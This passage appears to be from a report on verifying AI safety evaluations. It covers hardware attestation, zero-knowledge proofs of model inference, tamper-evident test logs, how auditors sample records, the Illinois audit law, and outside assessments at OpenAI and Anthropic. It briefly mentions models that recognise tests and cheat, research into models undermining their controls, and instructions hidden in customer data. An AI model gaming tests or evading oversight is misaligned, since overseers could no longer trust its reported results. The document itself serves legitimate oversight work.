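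The threat model covers attackers who intercept or forge network messages, and attackers with physical or administrator access who copy memory, reset the machine to an earlier state or infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It excludes attacks that only block messages, so a developer that hosts the TEE could stop a bad result from reaching the log. The auditor therefore still needs numbered test plans to notice that a result is missing.

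Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that might provoke toxic replies). They also ran the compressed model without a TEE, and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models.

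| Measure | In the TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (at most 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The test ran 110 times slower than on the GPU and cost about 48 times as much. (The paper's summary gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but its price table shows that this is for a processor without a TEE.) The TEE slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining gap came from using an ordinary processor. A test of a million tokens would cost $58 but take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about 5 times on GPUs with TEE support.

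The compression step is a weak point because the attestation proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed Llama scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the exam. The design still allows a developer to test the compressed version and serve the full one, which an auditor should accept only with separate evidence that the two are equally safe.

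### Proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that model weights W with the published hash H(W) produce answer y to question x, without revealing the weights. The checker doesn't have to trust any hardware.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for evaluations of many kinds of model. The software converts the model's calculation into a set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The developer runs the test as usual, then generates a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they all have the same weight hash and calculate the score. If the answers are sensitive, a further proof can reveal only the score.

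Such proofs were already practical for very small models. A regression with about 30 parameters, much like a simple loan model, took 0.1 seconds per proof. But proving a single token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB key. At that rate, proving 1,000 one-token test answers would take 32 days.

Proofs have since become much faster. A system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for rented models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 131 seconds for a 512-token test on a model of that size. That time covers only part of the model's calculation and excludes a one-off commitment to the weights, which takes about half an hour.

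In April 2026, Bicakci considered such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg (*Sable*, 2026) had proved 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU and that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds.

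| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Almost 15 minutes per proof | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, in part | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

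These times are not fully comparable because the proofs cover different things. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, notes that by default a FlashProve proof confirms only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. That is enough to check a multiple-choice answer but not a refund conversation. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if someone cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

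Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But each proof leaks some information about the model, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving a test of 1,000 conversations of that length would cost $64, little compared with the $2,000 assumed earlier for one of the shop's tests, and would take one GPU about 26 hours. Proving every answer to customers would be harder, because a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer itself. Pogorelec gives an overhead of 72 to 94 times for FlashProve.

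### Why the same model can give different answers

Even when the weights are public and everyone is honest, an auditor who repeats the test on another machine will often get answers whose hashes don't match the originals. This happens because computers round their results, and the order of the steps, which can differ between machines, affects the rounding.

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different software, or a different number of requests processed together, can change the order of addition. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and then, as Solberg notes, every later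 token can change too.

Sable avoids this by replacing the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number steps that always give the same results, but the replacement changes the model slightly. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests, the whole-number versions of two other models scored 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals. A developer using such proofs should therefore run its safety evaluations on the whole-number version and serve that same version.

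*TOPLOC*, a fingerprinting method, tolerates small numerical differences instead. The supplier stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, calculated from the model's internal values as it writes the answer. An auditor with the weights runs the same text through the model and checks whether the internal values are close enough to the stored ones. In the paper's own experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, even across different types of GPU. The auditor needs a copy of the weights, so the shop could not use TOPLOC on its supplier's private model.

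### Linking the tested model to the one in use

A developer can have its release software hash the weights at deployment and block startup if the result differs from the hash in the test record. This catches mistakes, such as loading the wrong file, but a dishonest operator can change the software.

Running the comparison inside a TEE makes it much harder to fake. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that checks the downloaded weights and configuration against fixed hashes before loading them, and starts only if the GPU passes its own attestation. *KNOX* (2026) adds an attestation to each answer that links the answer to the weights and the input. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that public logs can store the attestations, so an auditor can later find out what ran on a given day. Miller also reports that OpenAI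 said in November that it was testing private inference, which uses the same hardware to protect customers' prompts.

Challenging a random sample of answers costs less than proving every one. South and colleagues suggest letting a customer pick past answers and ask the supplier to prove that they came from the committed model. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of exposing a supplier that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19. The supplier has to store what it needs for a proof before it knows which answers the customer will pick, and a refusal to prove an answer has to count as a failure.

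The supplier can also prove only a random sample of the steps behind an answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier builds a Merkle tree of all the intermediate values and then reveals the few that the check requires. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the sample could miss a small change elsewhere in the calculation.

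All these methods need the supplier's cooperation. *From Models to Services* found only one defence against model swaps that a customer can use alone, Gao and colleagues' statistical comparison of answers. If the weights are private, this comparison can show only whether the service has changed since the customer's last sample.

| Method | What the supplier must provide | Extra computing cost | Main weakness |
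|---|---|---|---|
| Hash comparison at deployment | Honest release software | Almost none | The operator can fake it |
| Attestation with each answer | A TEE and inspectable software | Perhaps 5 times on suitable GPUs | Relies on the hardware maker |
| Proof of each answer | A commitment to the weights, and the proofs | 41 to 94 times | May not cover the whole reply |
| *TOPLOC* fingerprints | A fingerprint with each answer | Small | The auditor needs the weights |
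| Comparison of answers | Nothing | Less than a dollar per check | Cannot prove which model ran |

The shop can ask its supplier for attestations, but it is unlikely to get them for a small account. For now, its realistic option is to compare answers. A frontier developer could reasonably run its main safety evaluations in a TEE and publish the hash of the tested model, so that customers who receive attestations can check them against that hash.

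### The attested evaluation bundle

Bicakci applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that it followed those rules. For each proposal, the TEE would sign a bundle containing:

- a hash of the file the applicant submitted;
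- a hash of the cleaned text, after software has removed hidden content that might contain instructions to the model;
- a hash of everything the model read, including the agency's instructions and scoring rules;
- the attestation of the model, rules and software;
- the model's output and its hash;
- a timestamp from an outside authority.

An auditor could use the bundle to confirm that the agency scored the submitted file with the approved model and rules, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. The agency would have to log the hashes of the approved versions when it adopted them, so that it couldn't redefine "approved" after a complaint. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list of hashes. The paper describes a design and includes no measurements of speed or cost.

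A lender could use the same structure for its loan model, with the application in place of the proposal. If a borrower complained, the lender could prove which data the model used without revealing how the model works.

Bicakci says that attestation does not show that the model is accurate or unbiased, or that the scoring rules are sensible. It also can't guarantee that the cleaning step caught every hidden instruction, and it depends on the hardware being secure.

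### What remains unproved

Proof that a test ran does not show that the test was good. South and colleagues call their own method "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An attestation would still confirm a clean result if the test had no gift-card requests, or if the model had recognised the test.

TEEs require trust in the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that a checker can choose which attestation to trust. But each additional TEE is another place the weights could leak from. The prototype Schnabl and colleagues built also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind of cryptography that the weaknesses announced in December may affect. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead, so they are probably less exposed to those weaknesses.

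The hash of a model's weights doesn't cover the system around it. In September, the supplier could have proved that the support agent's weights were unchanged, but that proof wouldn't have shown that the shop had just added the address tool. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that an attestation should also cover the serving code, the sampling settings and any software that steers or filters the model's answers. *KNOX* extends its attestations to tools, so a checker can confirm that a tool ran only after every required safety check passed.

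The shop can at least record its own part of the system. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) recommends listing a hash for each component, including the system prompt, tools, document collection and final filters, in a manifest and comparing the manifest with what is running. The shop could do this every time the agent starts. Its insurer would still have to trust the shop's software to report the true hashes, unless that software also ran in a TEE. The manifest would have to leave out order and address data because they change all day. A malicious instruction hidden in a delivery address would therefore not change any of the hashes.

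## How an auditor checks the record

Suppose the shop wants cheaper fraud insurance, and in January 2027 the insurer sends an auditor to check the support agent's test records for 2026. The shop had adopted the schedule calculated earlier, anchored it on 1 January 2026 and sent the log's newest root to its bank every day since. The auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Get the 365 daily roots from the bank, not from the shop.
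2. Recompute each root from the shop's files and compare the two.
3. Compare the schedule with the entries in the log.
4. Compare the releases in the deployment log with the tests they should have triggered.
5. Check records in detail, all of them or a random sample.
6. Read transcripts and grade them again.
7. Rerun some of the tests.
8. Follow every failed test to a fix and a retest.

Software can recompute the roots in seconds. If they match up to 14 March but not from 15 March onwards, somebody has altered or lost a record that entered the log on 15 March. The mismatch doesn't show when that happened or whether it was deliberate, so the auditor should ask for the shop's second copy.

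Steps 3 and 4 might produce this table.

| Kind of test | Due | Result in the log | "Not run" entry | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift checks | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety evaluations | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-teaming rounds | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Triggered tests | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 37 | 2 | 2 |

The triggers were the supplier's new model in March, the return policy in June, the address tool in September, an edit to the agent's instructions in October and the forum trick in November. The October test is missing, which is worse than the missing drift check because customers used the edited agent before anybody had tested it. Another drift check followed two weeks after the missed one.

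The auditor should also check that September's result was anchored before the address tool went live, because a test that finished afterwards could not have stopped the release. The supplier's changes won't appear in the shop's deployment log, so for those the auditor needs the supplier's release notes and the shop's drift checks.

When rereading transcripts, the auditor should grade them before looking at the shop's grades, since it is easy to agree with a grade one has already seen.

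A rerun will not reproduce the original answers, and its result can be hard to interpret. Suppose the auditor repeats September's safety evaluation on 1,000 new requests and finds 4 wrongful refunds, where the shop had recorded 1 in 998. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in eight, so it is hardly evidence that the shop's record is false. But 4 in 1,000 has a 95% upper bound of 0.9%, above the shop's limit of 0.5%, so the agent could fail today even if the September record is true.

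For the failed test in March, the auditor looks for the name of the person who let the agent keep running, the reason, the fix, and a later test that the agent passed. It also helps to trace customer complaints and disputed payments back to the log, because a serious complaint that led to no entry may be the first sign that the log is incomplete.

### Tests that never entered the log

If the shop ran a test in May, disliked the result and never entered it, every root still matches.

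Anchoring the schedule in advance deals with part of this. The auditor knows that 36 tests were due on fixed dates and can count them. The shop can't swap a fortnightly schedule for a monthly one in December, because the bank holds a root that covers the original. Triggered tests have no dates in advance, so the shop has to log every release as it happens, preferably through the release software so that nobody has to remember to do it.

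The serial numbers on the test plans let an auditor spot tests that the shop planned and then dropped. If the log has results for plans 20 and 22 but not 21, the auditor can ask what happened to 21.

The shop should also make an entry for every due date, even when no test ran. An entry for 10 August might read "not run: supplier's service down, moved to 12 August". Without this rule, an empty date could mean that the test never ran, that it ran and went badly, or that someone forgot to file the result. The bank receives the root that evening, so nobody can make up the excuse in January. The auditor still has to judge the excuses. Two missed tests in 41 is unremarkable, but if both fell in the week after a release, the shop may have been avoiding results it expected to be bad.

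None of this catches an extra test that the shop ran in secret without a number. To find one, the auditor needs evidence from outside the log. The supplier's bills are a good source because testing a rented model costs money. If the logged tests account for 34,000 conversations and the supplier billed the test account for 41,000, the other 7,000 are enough for seven more tests, though they may be ordinary debugging. A shop determined to cheat could also run its secret tests through the account that serves customers, where they would be harder to spot. Beyond the bills, the auditor has to rely on the engineers, who know which tests they ran, so it makes sense to interview them without their managers.

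### How many records to sample

The formula for repeated attacks also works for sampling records. If 5% of the records are defective, the chance that 59 random samples include at least one defective record is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.952. A defect could be a wrong grade, a missing grader version or an exclusion without a reason.

| Share of defective records in a large log | Samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
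|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Sampling makes little sense for the shop's 37 results. If two were defective, the auditor would have to check 29 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and might as well check all 37. Sampling is much more useful for the 34,000 transcripts.

If all 59 sampled transcripts are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all the transcripts are defective. If one is defective, the true share could be as high as 7.8% at the same confidence level, and the auditor should find out what caused the defect before drawing a larger sample.

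Even a share well below 5% can change a result. Suppose that in March the shop had graded all 9 wrongful refunds as correct. A random sample of 59 from that test's 1,000 transcripts would have only a 42% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore read every transcript likely to matter, such as those with exclusions, reruns, changed grades or large refunds, and sample from the rest. A program can compare all 34,000 transcripts with the payment records.

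The auditor should choose the random sample only after the bank has the final root. Otherwise, the shop could alter the transcripts it knew the auditor would read.

### Three conclusions an auditor might sign

An auditor needs different evidence to confirm that the record is intact, that the shop followed its procedure, or that the agent is safe.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
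|---|---|---|
| The record is intact | Roots from an outside party, and the complete files to recompute them | Entries that were false from the start, and tests that nobody entered |
| The procedure was followed | A schedule and plans anchored in advance, the deployment log, results, "not run" entries, evidence of fixes, and outside sources such as bills | A procedure that tests for the wrong things or sets too loose a limit |
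| The system is safe enough for its use | Recent tests of the current version that cover real requests and likely attacks, plus incident data and the limits on what the system can do | New attacks, untested situations and changes since the last test |

An auditor could correctly confirm that the record was intact and the shop had followed the procedure, even if the agent got 30% of gift-card requests wrong. This would happen if every root matched and the shop ran all 41 tests on time, but no test included a gift card. Similarly, OpenAI ran its planned tests on GPT-4o in April 2025, but none of them measured flattery. A damaged record doesn't show that a system is unsafe either, since a harmless summariser is still harmless if someone loses its log.

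Evidence about how the system was built, or hardware attestation of which model the shop tested, can strengthen the case for safety but can't repair a poor test. An auditor should therefore limit any signed statement about safety to a version, a use and a date, for example that the agent's rate of wrongful refunds on ordinary requests was below 0.5% on 15 January, with 95% confidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends a public statement of each evaluation's boundaries, overall result and limitations. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model a partial assessment at one point in time, and said that judging the overall risk would take evidence they had not examined.

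### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It covers the same large developers as California's SB 53, those with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenues above $500 million, but not the shop or the lender.

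Such a developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit covers only the section of the Act that requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise its risk assessments and avoid misleading statements about risk. If the developer promises in its framework to run a test every six months, the auditor must check whether the tests took place. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit covers incidents only as far as the framework does.

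The audit covers procedure, and the Act does not require the auditor to decide whether any model is safe. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", which the Act does not define. The auditor must also describe and explain any "material deviations" and recommend improvements where appropriate. If a developer promised a test every six months and ran one after eight, one auditor could call that a material deviation and another a minor delay. The Act refers auditors to generally accepted standards, but they have little common practice to draw on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reports on outside audits vary greatly between developers and auditors, and often give little detail about methods.

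Under the independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not limit how many years the same firm can stay. The audit report must list the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and by restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of material. These restrictions could make it hard to compare one year's records with the next. The log's root would solve this, since it is short and reveals nothing about the tests. The auditor could print it in the report, and publishing the report would then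 anchor the whole log.

The Act's record-keeping rules are weaker. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, and must keep whatever it redacts from published documents for five years. It has no general duty to keep the test records themselves, so an auditor with a right to see a transcript may find that it has been deleted. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must keep evaluation results for ten years, regardless of the Act.

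Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report.

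A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Companies may fear a published report that they broke their promises more than they fear the penalty. The Act also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report violations to the authorities, which could help uncover tests that the company never logged.

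### Voluntary reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2028, much of the outside checking in the US depends on what developers agree to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for a roughly yearly review of whether the company followed its own procedures, and for external review of its Risk Reports. The yearly review resembles the Illinois audit. Reviewing a Risk Report is harder, because the reviewer must judge whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusions about danger.

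OpenAI has invited four outside organisations to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, 16 November 2026). METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples of its transcripts and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

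Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to assess OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can read models' raw reasoning, many past transcripts and some unpublished evaluations. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

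These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and Transluce itself rejects that description. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

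Restrictions on conversations with employees seriously hamper an auditor looking for missing tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Like a "not run" entry, such a statement at least lets readers see where the gap is.

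Publication terms can vary a lot even for one evaluator. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that METR did not need approval from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI to publish its Frontier Risk Report, although all four had given it non-public information. METR still removed some context from that report without marking each removal. The same paper warns about exit clauses, which let a developer stop bad findings from being published, so that the public learns only that a review took place.

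### Doubts about evaluators

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors they have selected. Because companies usually choose who examines them, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it works for free.

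*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also describes close staff and funding ties between evaluators, AI companies and charities connected with effective altruism. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. According to the post, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one.

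These ties don't prove that any particular finding is biased, and some people in a field this small will inevitably have worked together. But the gaps also matter for Illinois, because the Act bars financial interests between the developer and the audit firm but may require only that the report disclose a job offer to one of the auditors as a conflict of interest.

Evaluators also have practical problems that independence rules can't fix. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get days of access instead of weeks, often through a rate-limited connection shared with other testers. Models also cheat more and recognise more tests. Even an honest evaluator could easily miss in three days what a determined attacker would find in a month.

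### Whether companies act on the findings

The best evidence on what happens afterwards comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). The study collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

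For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access only if the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a weakness quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* claims that testing by the US and UK institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. That may well be true, and some fixes for dangerous weaknesses have to stay secret. But if a company doesn't document the link between a finding and a fix, outsiders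 can't tell a private repair from no repair.

Evaluations can also have effects that the study's count of company responses misses. NPR reports that a recent assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's model development prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation.

Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. The Illinois Act includes rules on access and publication, and it requires auditors to recommend improvements where they find material deviations, but it doesn't expressly require the developer to adopt or answer their recommendations.

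A company can add that step itself. When the insurer's auditor reports the missing October test, the shop can log the finding with a named person responsible for it and a deadline of, say, 30 days. It can then log the repair or a signed reason for doing nothing. The next auditor can count the findings that have no repair or signed reason.
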